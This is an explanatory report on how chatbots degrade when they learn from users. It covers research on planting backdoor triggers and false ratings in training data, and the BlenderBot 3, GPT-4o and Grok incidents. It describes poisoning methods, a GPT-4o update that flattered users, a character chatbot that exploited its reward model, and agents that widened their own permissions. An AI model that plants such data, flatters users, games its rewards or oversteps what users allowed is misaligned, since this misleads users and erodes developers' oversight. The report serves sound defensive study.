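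Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that one kind of damage depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

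The team found the same pattern when they retrained finished chat models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

But a hidden trigger favours the attacker, because the phrase appears nowhere in the clean text and so nothing there teaches the model to respond to it normally. General rudeness is different, because every polite conversation is an example of the opposite. The result therefore does not show that 250 insults could make a chatbot with millions of users rude to all of them. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger, and they did not test whether one would survive the safety training that developers normally add.

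People can plant text in a chatbot's training data without ever talking to the chatbot. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that posting in websites' public comment sections is a feasible way to do this. A developer who never trains on users' chats may therefore still train on planted text.

Users can also corrupt a chatbot through ratings. Many chatbots let users mark a reply as good or bad, and developers can turn those marks into a reward signal. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in a model with 7 billion weights using only prompts and ratings. The attack worked even though learning from ratings looks safer than imitating users, since a rater can only judge what the chatbot has written.

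One test used an invented animal called a wag. Before the attack, the model answered 5% of multiple-choice questions by choosing the false claim that wags exist. After training on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them planted, it did so in 51% or 65% of questions, depending on the version of the attack. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 planted ratings to 10,000 honest ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. Its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed.

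The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. When asked open questions about the animal or the news, it reverted to what it had learned earlier, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were planted. Hillel and colleagues got 16% false answers only when they planted 5,000 of 10,000 ratings. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach, appearing in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions after 200 planted ratings. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new claim. If so, a campaign to make a chatbot abusive has an advantage, because a model trained on internet text can already produce insults.

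### Damage without an attacker

Retraining can also make a chatbot less safe when nobody is trying to corrupt it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two models with about 7 billion weights obeyed harmful requests more often after training on harmless material such as mathematics problems and computer code. Adding hostile examples to the training material made this worse.

The loss of safety can build up from one update to the next. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports that a chat model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and finally 24.9 as researchers retrained it on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn. With the paper's proposed protective method, the score was still 81.6 at the end. A developer whose chatbot becomes less safe after learning from its users therefore can't assume that hostile users caused the change. To find out, the developer would need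 to compare the chatbot with a copy retrained on the same amount of harmless chat.

Persistent memory can drift similarly. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied personal agents, which keep notes about a user and can act on the user's behalf. A user might write "just send it" about one email, and the agent might record that it need not ask before sending emails. The researchers simulated everyday conversations of 24 turns, then scored the notes for changes like this. The average score was about as high as after conversations in which they had inserted a malicious instruction.

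The repair was simple because the damage was in the chatbot's notes rather than its weights. A second model reviewed each change to the notes and undid the dangerous ones. This brought the harm score close to zero, but the second model also undid many harmless changes.

Nearly all the experiments on weights used batch retraining. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) came closer to online learning by giving four models the same hostile conversations with weight updates switched on and off. They found that the updates raised compliance with harmful requests by 13 percentage points on average, although screening the incoming messages flagged every attack.

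### A simple model of speed

None of this work measured how a chatbot changes over weeks of exposure to a hostile public, but simple arithmetic can at least show which quantities matter.

Suppose that a share *q* of each new batch of data is hostile, and that each update moves the system a fraction *a* of the way towards the new batch. The system keeps 1 − *a* of what it had before. If *h* is the hostile share of what it has absorbed, then each update gives

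new *h* = (1 − *a*) × old *h* + *a* × *q*.

Starting from a clean system, the hostile share after *n* updates is

*h* = *q*(1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*).

If *q* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.1, then 30% of the new data is hostile and each update moves the system a tenth of the way towards the new data. The first update brings the hostile share to 3%. The second keeps nine tenths of that and adds another 3%, for a total of 5.7%. The share keeps rising in smaller steps towards a limit of 30%, and passes the halfway point at the seventh update, when it reaches 15.7%.

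The number of updates the chatbot needs to get halfway to its final state doesn't depend on *q*. With *a* = 0.1, it takes seven updates whether 30% of the data is hostile or 3%. A larger share of hostile data makes the chatbot worse in the end, but only larger updates make it get there sooner.

How soon the public notices depends on both. If the public notices once the hostile share reaches 5%, a chatbot with 30% hostile data reaches that level at the second update, one with 6% reaches it at the eighteenth, and one with 4% never reaches it.

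Seven updates take seven minutes if the system learns every minute, 35 hours at Cursor's fastest rate of one update every five hours, and seven months if it learns once a month. This comparison assumes that *a* is the same in each case, which is unlikely because a minute of conversation provides much less material than a month of it. If a developer took a monthly update with *a* = 0.1 and spread the same learning evenly over every minute of the month, each update would move the system by about 0.00024%, and reaching the halfway point would still take more than six months.

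Online learning is therefore not necessarily faster than batch retraining. It is faster only if the system learns more from each hour of conversation.

The same arithmetic applies to recovery. If all the hostile users left after the seventh update, each clean update would remove a tenth of the remaining hostile share. It would take another seven updates to halve that share and 27 to bring it below 1%. This fits the story of the programmer who waited some months for his racist bot to improve. Rolling the bot back to a version from before the attack would remove the hostile share immediately.

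### Where the model fails

Real chatbots don't follow the formula's assumption that the hostile share of a system's replies equals the hostile share of what it has absorbed. After a single retraining at an injection rate of 30%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 60.5% of abusive prompts, twice the formula's maximum. With ordinary prompts the rate was below that maximum, but it rose more steeply than the formula predicts. When the injection rate tripled from 10% to 30%, toxic replies increased more than sixfold instead of tripling. A neural network learns when to be hostile as well as how often, which the formula doesn't account for.

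In one test by Hillel and colleagues, planted ratings made up 1% of the data and raised the rate at which the model chose a false headline by 39 percentage points.

In the formula, every hostile example also has a small effect. In the experiment with planted documents, however, the attack failed below a threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. If there is such a threshold, a chatbot could train on some abuse for months without visible harm and then change within an update or two.

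Even a general loss of quality isn't proportional to the amount of bad data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a known share of the text used to train models, then measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. They prove that under smooth conditions, doubling a small corrupted share should roughly quadruple that decline. Their measurements followed a power law, in which doubling the share always multiplies the decline by the same factor, but the factor differed from four and changed with model size and training length.

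Adding harmless data can even increase the damage. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers generated by a copy of itself instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but each request for one mentioned the name Michael. After this training the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists whose requests mentioned another name or no name, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They explain that the name and the task always occurred together in the first set, so the model did not learn to connect the hidden habit with the name. In their account, it learned the connection from the contrast with the ordinary lists.

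In a version with 30,000 lists in total, the effect was strongest when 30% of the lists came from the German-speaking copy and vanished when all of them did, although according to the formula the damage should have been greatest at 100%. The researchers saw a weaker form of the effect with misbehaviour. A model barely changed when it was trained only on examples of cheating on tests, given under an instruction that encouraged cheating. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were harmful, compared with 15.7% when four fifths of the training examples were harmless. A developer who tests suspicious data by training a model on that data alone may therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

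*SafeAnchor* reports successive safety scores that roughly test the formula's shape, though no hostile users were involved. The formula makes the first loss the largest and each later one smaller. The score actually fell by 13.1 points at the first update, then by 16.8, 17.9, 10.9 and 7.8, so a small first loss is poor evidence that the next will be smaller. Fitting the formula to the first update, and assuming that the score was heading for zero, gives a predicted score of about 42 after the fifth update, but the actual score was 24.9.

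Filters are easier to include. If a filter removes a share *r* of the hostile data and nothing else, *q* becomes *q*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *qr*). With 30% hostile data, a filter that catches 97% of it leaves a hostile share of about 1.3%. A filter that catches 70%, like the one that detected only insults, leaves 11.4%. The halfway point still comes at the seventh update, but the limit is much lower. However, *r* doesn't stay the same, because attackers who discover what gets through will send more of it.

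Hostile replies may also attract more hostile users, as they probably did when screenshots of Tay appeared on 4chan. If 5% of the new data is hostile at first, and every percentage point of hostility in the chatbot adds 0.8 points to that figure, the limit rises from 5% to 25%. With *a* = 0.1, the chatbot passes the old limit at the twelfth update and keeps getting worse. If every point of hostility adds a full point or more, the chatbot's hostility rises until all the new data is hostile. The laboratory experiments can't show how strong this feedback is, because their hostile users were programs that attacked at a fixed rate, however the chatbot replied.

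## BlenderBot 3: public conversations, delayed training

In August 2022 Meta opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to the American public, planning to use their conversations to improve it. The chatbot had 175 billion weights, more than 400 times as many as the larger chatbot in the 2023 poisoning experiment, and its users were real people rather than programs. Meta later published many of the conversations and described how it had trained on them, so outsiders can trace how users' conversations went into a new version, which they can't do for Tay.

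### A chatbot that would learn later

In their paper on BlenderBot 3, Shuster and colleagues cite Tay as a warning and state that their model "is not updated online". Meta planned to retrain it repeatedly on batches of data instead, so its weights did not change while people chatted with it.

The bot could still say different things to different people, because it searched the internet and kept notes on each user in persistent memory. A safety classifier checked its replies and replaced any that looked unsafe with a stock line. Users could mark a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down and give a reason for disliking it. They had to be over 18 and agree not to provoke offensive replies on purpose. According to the launch post by Shuster and colleagues, the website also let users see which notes and search results the bot had used for a reply, so they could look for the source of a shocking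 answer.

### The first weekend

BlenderBot 3 went online on Friday 5 August. By Monday it had told Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, that Donald Trump was still president, and had apparently called Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich", according to *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022). It also gave Horwitz conflicting opinions of Trump and praised the Indian leader Narendra Modi as the world's greatest president.

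Several journalists assumed that users had taught the bot these things. Bloomberg News' *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) mentioned Tay and defined chatbots as software that "learns from interactions with the public". The title of Popular Science's *Meta’s new chatbot is already parroting users’ prejudice and misinformation* implied the same. Horwitz guessed, in a post preserved in the AI Incident Database, that people had "pounded" the bot with messages for and against Trump. Meta's launch post had encouraged this assumption by saying that the more people interacted with the model, "the more it learns from its experiences".

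The remarks can't have come from retraining on the public's conversations, because Meta had not yet done any. They could have come from OPT-175B, the language model on which Meta built the bot. It was trained partly on Reddit discussions, which contain plenty of antisemitism and arguments about elections. A search could also return a page claiming that Trump had won, and users could lead the bot towards a subject within a conversation. Any of these could explain its conflicting opinions of Trump.

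Meta didn't take the bot down. On 8 August Joelle Pineau, who managed the company's fundamental AI research, added a note to the launch post in which she called the offensive replies "painful" but said public trials were necessary. She reported that Meta had collected 70,000 conversations and that users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's replies as inappropriate. *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022) reported her note as a defence of the launch. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay after 16 hours, but BlenderBot 3 was still collecting conversations more than three months later. Leaving it up was less risky than leaving up a bot that learned from users as it talked to them, because hostile users could provoke offensive replies but couldn't make its weights worse.

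Pineau's figure understated the problem because it counted only the replies that users reported. For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) paid workers to read a sample of the bot's messages from the following months. The workers judged 1.1% of them inappropriate, about ten times the share that users had flagged.

### What the public typed

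Meta eventually published over 353,000 conversations from people who had agreed to share them, with about 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu and colleagues describe about 30% of the participants as adversarial or toxic, but they classified conversations rather than people. They put a conversation in this group if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. The average conversation had 23 messages, and two flagged messages were enough at that length. The group therefore included conversations with people who briefly tested the bot's limits as well as with people who abused it throughout. It made up 26% of the 227,637 conversations that the researchers analysed most closely.

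The bot was much more polite than its users, even when they provoked it. In adversarial conversations, the paid workers judged 23% of the human messages and 2.4% of the bot's to be inappropriate. In the other conversations, the figures were 4.8% and 0.6%. The bot was thus about four times as likely to reply inappropriately when provoked.

Publicity may have attracted many of the hostile users. Before the launch, Meta tested the bot with a small group recruited through advertisements, who were much less hostile and seldom brought up divisive politics. After the launch and the press coverage, many users wanted to talk about politics, Facebook or Meta's chief executive. This fits the idea that offensive replies attract people who want more of them, though people who click on an advertisement may differ from other users anyway. Xu and colleagues think the setting matters too. In the team's earlier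 role-playing game, where players earned points for playing a medieval character well, most people behaved.

Hostile users also gave much honest feedback. In adversarial conversations, the paid workers approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had liked and 76.6% of those that had received no feedback. The gap was slightly wider in ordinary conversations, where the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. Complaints were less reliable, since the workers approved of 45.8% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate. Meta therefore couldn't trust every rating, but it would lose useful ones if it discarded all feedback from hostile users.

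### Judging users by their record

The team had prepared for this problem in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), where they looked for hostile users as well as hostile messages. They built a test called SafetyMix, in which simulated users submit messages labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and a classifier must learn from those labels to tell the two apart. Paid workers had written the messages for an earlier project, so the researchers knew the correct labels and could falsify as many as they liked.

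Each run trained on 200 messages, about ten per user. In the basic attack, half the users were hostile and gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The researchers then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. They averaged its error rates on safe and unsafe text, so guessing would give an average error of 50%.

Their defence first divides the training data into parts and trains a classifier on all but one of them. It then compares this classifier's predictions for the remaining part with the labels that users gave, and repeats this for every part. A label is suspect if the prediction contradicts it, and a user is suspect if predictions contradict too many of their labels. The developer can remove the suspect messages, everything from the suspect users, or both. These are the resulting error rates, in per cent:

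| Treatment of the training data | No hostile users | Half usually give the wrong label | Half submit only unsafe text marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything | 4 | 31 | 21 |
| Remove suspect messages | 5 | 19 | 31 |
| Remove suspect users | 6 | 23 | 38 |
| Remove suspect users and messages | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| Score each message partly by its user's record | 4 | 15 | 30 |
| Remove exactly the false labels | 4 | 8 | 5 |

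The last row is an ideal that no developer could reach, because it relies on the researchers' knowledge of which labels were false. Removing both suspect users and suspect messages came fairly close to it against users who usually gave the wrong label. Removing only suspect users did worse, partly because it also discarded the fifth of hostile users' labels that were correct. Even the best method removed 83% of the false labels, but nearly half of the labels it removed were correct.

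A user's record helps because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a classifier contradicts one correct label in ten and nine false labels in ten, and its mistakes are independent. A single contradicted label is weak evidence against a user. But if each user labels ten messages, only about one in 600 honest users will have five or more labels contradicted, compared with about 98% of users who give the wrong label 80% of the time.

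The method in the fifth row of the table uses the record without removing anybody completely. It scores each label as

score = *α* × trust in this label + (1 − *α*) × average trust in the user's other labels.

Trust in a label is the probability the classifier gives it, and *α* sets how much the message itself counts relative to the user's other labels. Suppose that Nora and Kit both mark "You know what left-handed people are like with money" as safe, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.6. Nora's other labels have an average trust of 0.9, and Kit's have 0.3. With *α* = 0.5, Nora's label scores 0.75 and Kit's scores 0.45. If the developer removes labels that score below 0.5, Nora's stays and Kit's goes. Kit can still contribute, since an obviously correct label with a trust of 0.9 would score 0.6.

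A patient attacker could exploit this. If Kit had first built up an average of 0.9 with honest labels, a false label with a trust of 0.2 would score 0.55 and stay in the data.

The removal methods failed against users who submitted only unsafe text, worded to be hard to recognize, and marked all of it safe. Training on all the data gave an error rate of 21%, while the removal methods gave between 28% and 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that this attack is hard to counter because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such disguised text, but that doesn't explain why removal made things worse. Removing suspect users deleted 63% of the false labels and no correct ones, yet it produced the highest error rate. Each run used only 200 training messages, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems, but they show that filtering can raise the error rate.

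This attack also most closely resembles training a chatbot to imitate its users, because that training treats everything they type as a good example. Ju and colleagues point out that the same was true of BlenderBot 3's conversations. They tested their idea on 527 human messages from 81 of these conversations, using an existing safety classifier. Paid workers decided which messages were bad. Considering a user's other messages identified the bad ones more accurately than judging each message alone. However, the experiment measured only detection, and they didn't retrain a chatbot on the remaining messages.

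### From ratings to BlenderBot 3x

Meta published the retrained chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, in June 2023, about ten months after BlenderBot 3 launched. The experiments used conversations up to 17 November 2022. Xu and colleagues first removed personal details, then asked paid workers to rate about 23,000 messages as good or bad, usually with three workers per message.

They used these ratings to train a reward model, which predicts whether people would call a message good. A model trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public was right 80.7% of the time. Leaving out users whose ratings often contradicted the model's predictions, as Ju and colleagues had proposed, raised this only to 82.0%. Training on the much smaller set of paid ratings raised it to 88.8%, and combining the two sets raised it to 89.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the paid ratings, because paid workers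 also supplied the correct answers for the test. But the model trained on paid ratings was also better at recognizing unsafe text in a separate test, scoring 90.4% against 79.4% for the model trained on public ratings.

The researchers then used the reward model to label the bot's past replies, including the great majority that nobody had rated. They used standard training to make the good replies more likely. For the bad replies, they used a method called Cringe loss. At each word of a bad reply, it picks another word to which the chatbot also gives a high probability, and trains the chatbot to make that word more likely than the original.

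They compared several ways of using the data on a version with 3 billion weights. Training it to imitate everything users had typed lowered the share of its replies that the reward model called good from 82.9% to 79.0%. This is the nearest thing to a test of what would have happened if Meta had let BlenderBot 3 copy the public. The drop was modest, but dull or irrelevant replies also lower the score, so it doesn't show how offensive the model became. Imitating players had improved the model in the role-playing game, but BlenderBot 3's users were more hostile, and people often talk to an assistant in ways it shouldn't imitate.

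Training the bot on its own replies, sorted into good and bad, raised the score to 90.4%. In a second round, the improved model wrote new replies, the reward model sorted those too, and further training raised the score to 94.5%. These scores overstate the method's benefit because the reward model that produced them had also chosen the training examples.

One round of training on sorted data did not make the small model safer. In the most hostile conversations, 59.8% of its replies were safe, compared with 64.2% before the training. The researchers therefore gave it examples of changing the subject after an unsafe message. When every example used the same stock line, the model used it far too often, and its quality score fell to 39.7%. Varying the line and training the model not to use it in harmless conversations brought the score back to 90.4%, with 99.6% of replies safe in the most hostile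 conversations.

The full-size model went through three rounds of sorting and training. Before each round, Xu and colleagues discarded replies labelled good if they came from conversations with users who had also typed unsafe messages. Suppose one of these users typed "Left-handed people are thieves" and the bot agreed. The safety classifier might have blocked the reply at the time, and the reward model might have labelled it bad later. If both missed it, the researchers would still have discarded it because of the user's other messages.

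Paid workers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The share they judged inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Both results came from 213 conversations that the researchers chose because they were safe up to the rated reply, so they measure how the new model treated polite users. The public also preferred BlenderBot 3x in a small live trial, liking 3.47% of its replies and disliking 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for BlenderBot 3.

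BlenderBot 3x therefore shows that a developer can improve a chatbot by retraining it on conversations with a partly hostile public. It doesn't show that the ten-month delay was necessary. The delay left time for paid ratings, sorting and comparison with the old version, but a developer could do this work faster, or could wait ten months without doing it.

### Learning from deployment after BlenderBot

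BlenderBot 3x seems to have been the last BlenderBot model. Meta released the conversations for other researchers to use, and Xu and colleagues provided a way to load only those in which the user had never triggered the safety classifier. Members of the team continued to work on the same problem with other models.

Later Meta projects relied less on identifying hostile users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI assistant would get a heart from the user. They kept hostile users' examples in its training data, because filtering out unsafe examples had barely helped, and countered them with a separate reward for safety. When hearts had the largest weight, users gave 28% more of them, but the scores for safety and helpfulness fell. The model also learned to sign off with lines like "Bye!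 Sending Love!", because ordinary users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat.

A written correction contains more information than a heart reaction. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a million conversations with ChatGPT and found that users corrected or refined an earlier request in 26.5% of their messages. They had a model rewrite its answer using each correction, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. To guard against harmful corrections, they discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. However, their system learned from a fixed collection of old conversations, so users never reacted to what it had just learned.

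Meta did repeat the whole cycle in a commercial product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between August 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight versions trained partly on users' conversations, about one every five weeks. Each had to pass automated checks and a review by people trying to make it misbehave. Meta then compared it with the current version for a week on a fraction of its users. The company had a commercial reason to train on new conversations quickly. In one trial, training on prompts from the latest version's conversations increased a measure of chatbot use by 10.6% compared with training on older prompts.

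Nie and colleagues still found users' reactions noisy after extensive filtering, and relied mainly on the judgements of trained raters. The twelfth version went wrong anyway. On prompts from users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but in the live trial the same measure of use fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the chatbot had learned to get high scores from the reward model without writing replies that people liked better, and now treats any such figure above 65% as a warning.

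Ju and colleagues left open whether a chatbot's mistakes would build up or correct themselves if it repeatedly learned from its users. They couldn't test this with BlenderBot 3x, because all three rounds of its training used the same collection of public conversations. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied the question with simulated users and small models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day, such as finding a product in an online shop, and trained every night on the attempts a judge accepted as successful. Kongsilp ran 127 trials, some lasting a simulated year.

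Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. In another set of trials, a separate program judged each attempt from the user's reaction, but it counted polite remarks as approval even when the user had given up. Three of the five models collapsed after learning from these mistakes on the first night. A more careful judge, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five models close to the best achievable result for two weeks. They then slowly declined because they had too little to learn from, although almost all of it was correct. Across 97 of the two-week shopping trials, models tended to do worse when failed attempts made up a larger share of what they learned from (correlation −0.81).

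These models were tiny, and their users were simulated and mostly polite, so the speed of the collapse may not apply to a large chatbot. But the result shows that mistakes can build up without an attacker. In a customer-service test where customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked, 80% of the lessons came from failures that customers had thanked it for. Checking each user's record for hostility wouldn't have helped, because their thanks were sincere.

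## GPT-4o and Grok in 2025: failures despite reviewed updates

Sincere approval from users had already skewed a chatbot's training on a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In July, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on X, formerly Twitter.

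Neither OpenAI nor xAI let users change its chatbot's weights during a conversation. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings and checked the result before release. According to xAI, hostile posts in Grok's context led it to produce hostile replies.

### A new reward for pleasing people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them in one model. That model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then writes its own answers, and training continues with several reward signals based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

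The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An extra signal can do this even if nobody alters the main one. One user mockingly asked ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and heard that the idea had potential. Suppose that the main signal gives a frank answer to this question 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total scores are

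frank answer = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The frank answer scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. At *w* = 0.2 it scores 0.74 against 0.66, but at *w* = 0.4 it scores 0.68 against 0.72, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights. They also illustrate another of OpenAI's suspicions, that several changes which had looked beneficial individually made the model flatter users when combined. Two changes that each gave users' approval a weight of 0.2 would pass if tested separately, but together they would raise the weight to 0.4 and the flattering answer would score higher.

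OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said only that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as something OpenAI already used to shape its models. The later account called these ratings an additional signal, which surprised the programmer Simon Willison (2025) because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. He had some reason to be surprised, though the company may have used them before in some other way. Nobody had attacked the system. Honest ratings were enough to corrupt OpenAI's model, whereas Hillel and colleagues had to plant dishonest ones to corrupt a model in the laboratory.

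### Four checks

OpenAI then put the model through its usual checks, starting with offline tests, which are fixed collections of questions on mathematics, programming, conversation and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

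Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that this testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. The Times' sources, however, say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

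Failing a safety test could stop a release, but the tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, such as people seeking help with an attack. A model that told a well-meaning person that a bad idea was brilliant could pass them all. OpenAI did test for some other kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, but used those results more to track its progress than to block a launch.

Finally, the company gave the model to a small number of users and compared them with users of the existing version. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used ChatGPT. The new version, known internally as HH, did best of several candidates. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

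The model had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial, but a few testers felt that something was "off". OpenAI released it because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was giving the numbers more weight than the testers' concerns. Hill and Valentino-DeVries suggest this mistake was easy to make because the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success for the team in charge, while the testers could not quantify their concern.

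The user trial was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings to judge it, so a version that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well. When Meta's twelfth character chatbot learned to exploit its reward model, the live trial exposed the problem because people used the chatbot less. OpenAI's trial had the same bias as its training, so only the testers were in a position to contradict the results.

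### Out in a weekend

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users immediately complained about unearned praise, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The flawed model was available to everyone for about two days before the first repair, and to some people for up to five days.

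OpenAI could roll back so quickly because it still had the earlier weights. But that version, a late March release called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to return to an even older version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback fully fixes a fault only if the last update introduced it. If the fault built up over several updates, the developer must either keep part of it or lose some improvements.

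This makes it hard to say how much harm the April update did. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including some who died. But the update was in use for only a few days, and the article describes ChatGPT validating some people's delusions through the spring and summer, so the cases are better evidence about the versions OpenAI kept.

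### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was people's impressions and the user trial had gone well. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version first. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first explanation, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and offer a choice of personalities.

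OpenAI made some of these changes within months. Employees sped up the work they had already begun on sycophancy tests. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at recognizing mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. By the autumn, users could choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly".

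The promise to let impressions stop a release is harder to assess, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't mention a case that tested it. They do report that commercial pressure returned. In October the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was one of the measures on which HH had beaten its rivals.

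### Grok on 8 July

People on X can tag Grok in a post and get a public answer, usually a short one. On 8 July 2025, a troll account named Cindy Steinberg described children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas as "future fascists". Grok linked such remarks to people with Jewish surnames. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It also embraced the name "MechaHitler".

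xAI apologized late on Friday 11 July and blamed a change in the bot's instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the statement, and a Dutch-language web page, *Groks instructies*, preserves what appears to be a fuller copy. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code that ran upstream of the bot, separate from the language model itself. The update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and, according to the fuller copy, switched the bot off at about 3:13 pm. The instructions had been active for 16 hours, by coincidence almost exactly as long as Tay was online.

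xAI removed parts of the added text to see which ones caused the trouble, and identified three. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to answer like a human, keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said. According to xAI, these lines led the bot to abandon its values for the sake of an engaging answer and to reinforce whatever users had already written in the thread, including hate speech.

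### Why it took effect at once

Suppose that three people on X have been insulting left-handed people, and a fourth tags Grok to ask what it thinks. The software combines the standing instructions, the thread and the question into one text. The model then writes its reply by using its weights to calculate which words are likely to come next. With ordinary instructions, the model uses the insults to work out what the conversation is about. If it is instructed to match the tone of the thread, it also uses them as a pattern for its answer. If it is also instructed not to worry about causing offence, it is less likely to soften that answer.

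Neither user posts nor standing instructions change the model's weights, because the model calculates each reply afresh from the text it receives. A user's post mainly affects replies in its own thread, but the standing instructions go into every reply, so xAI's change to them altered Grok for everyone within moments. On the Sunday night, OpenAI used the same property to mitigate GPT-4o's failure, editing its instructions because replacing the weights would take longer.

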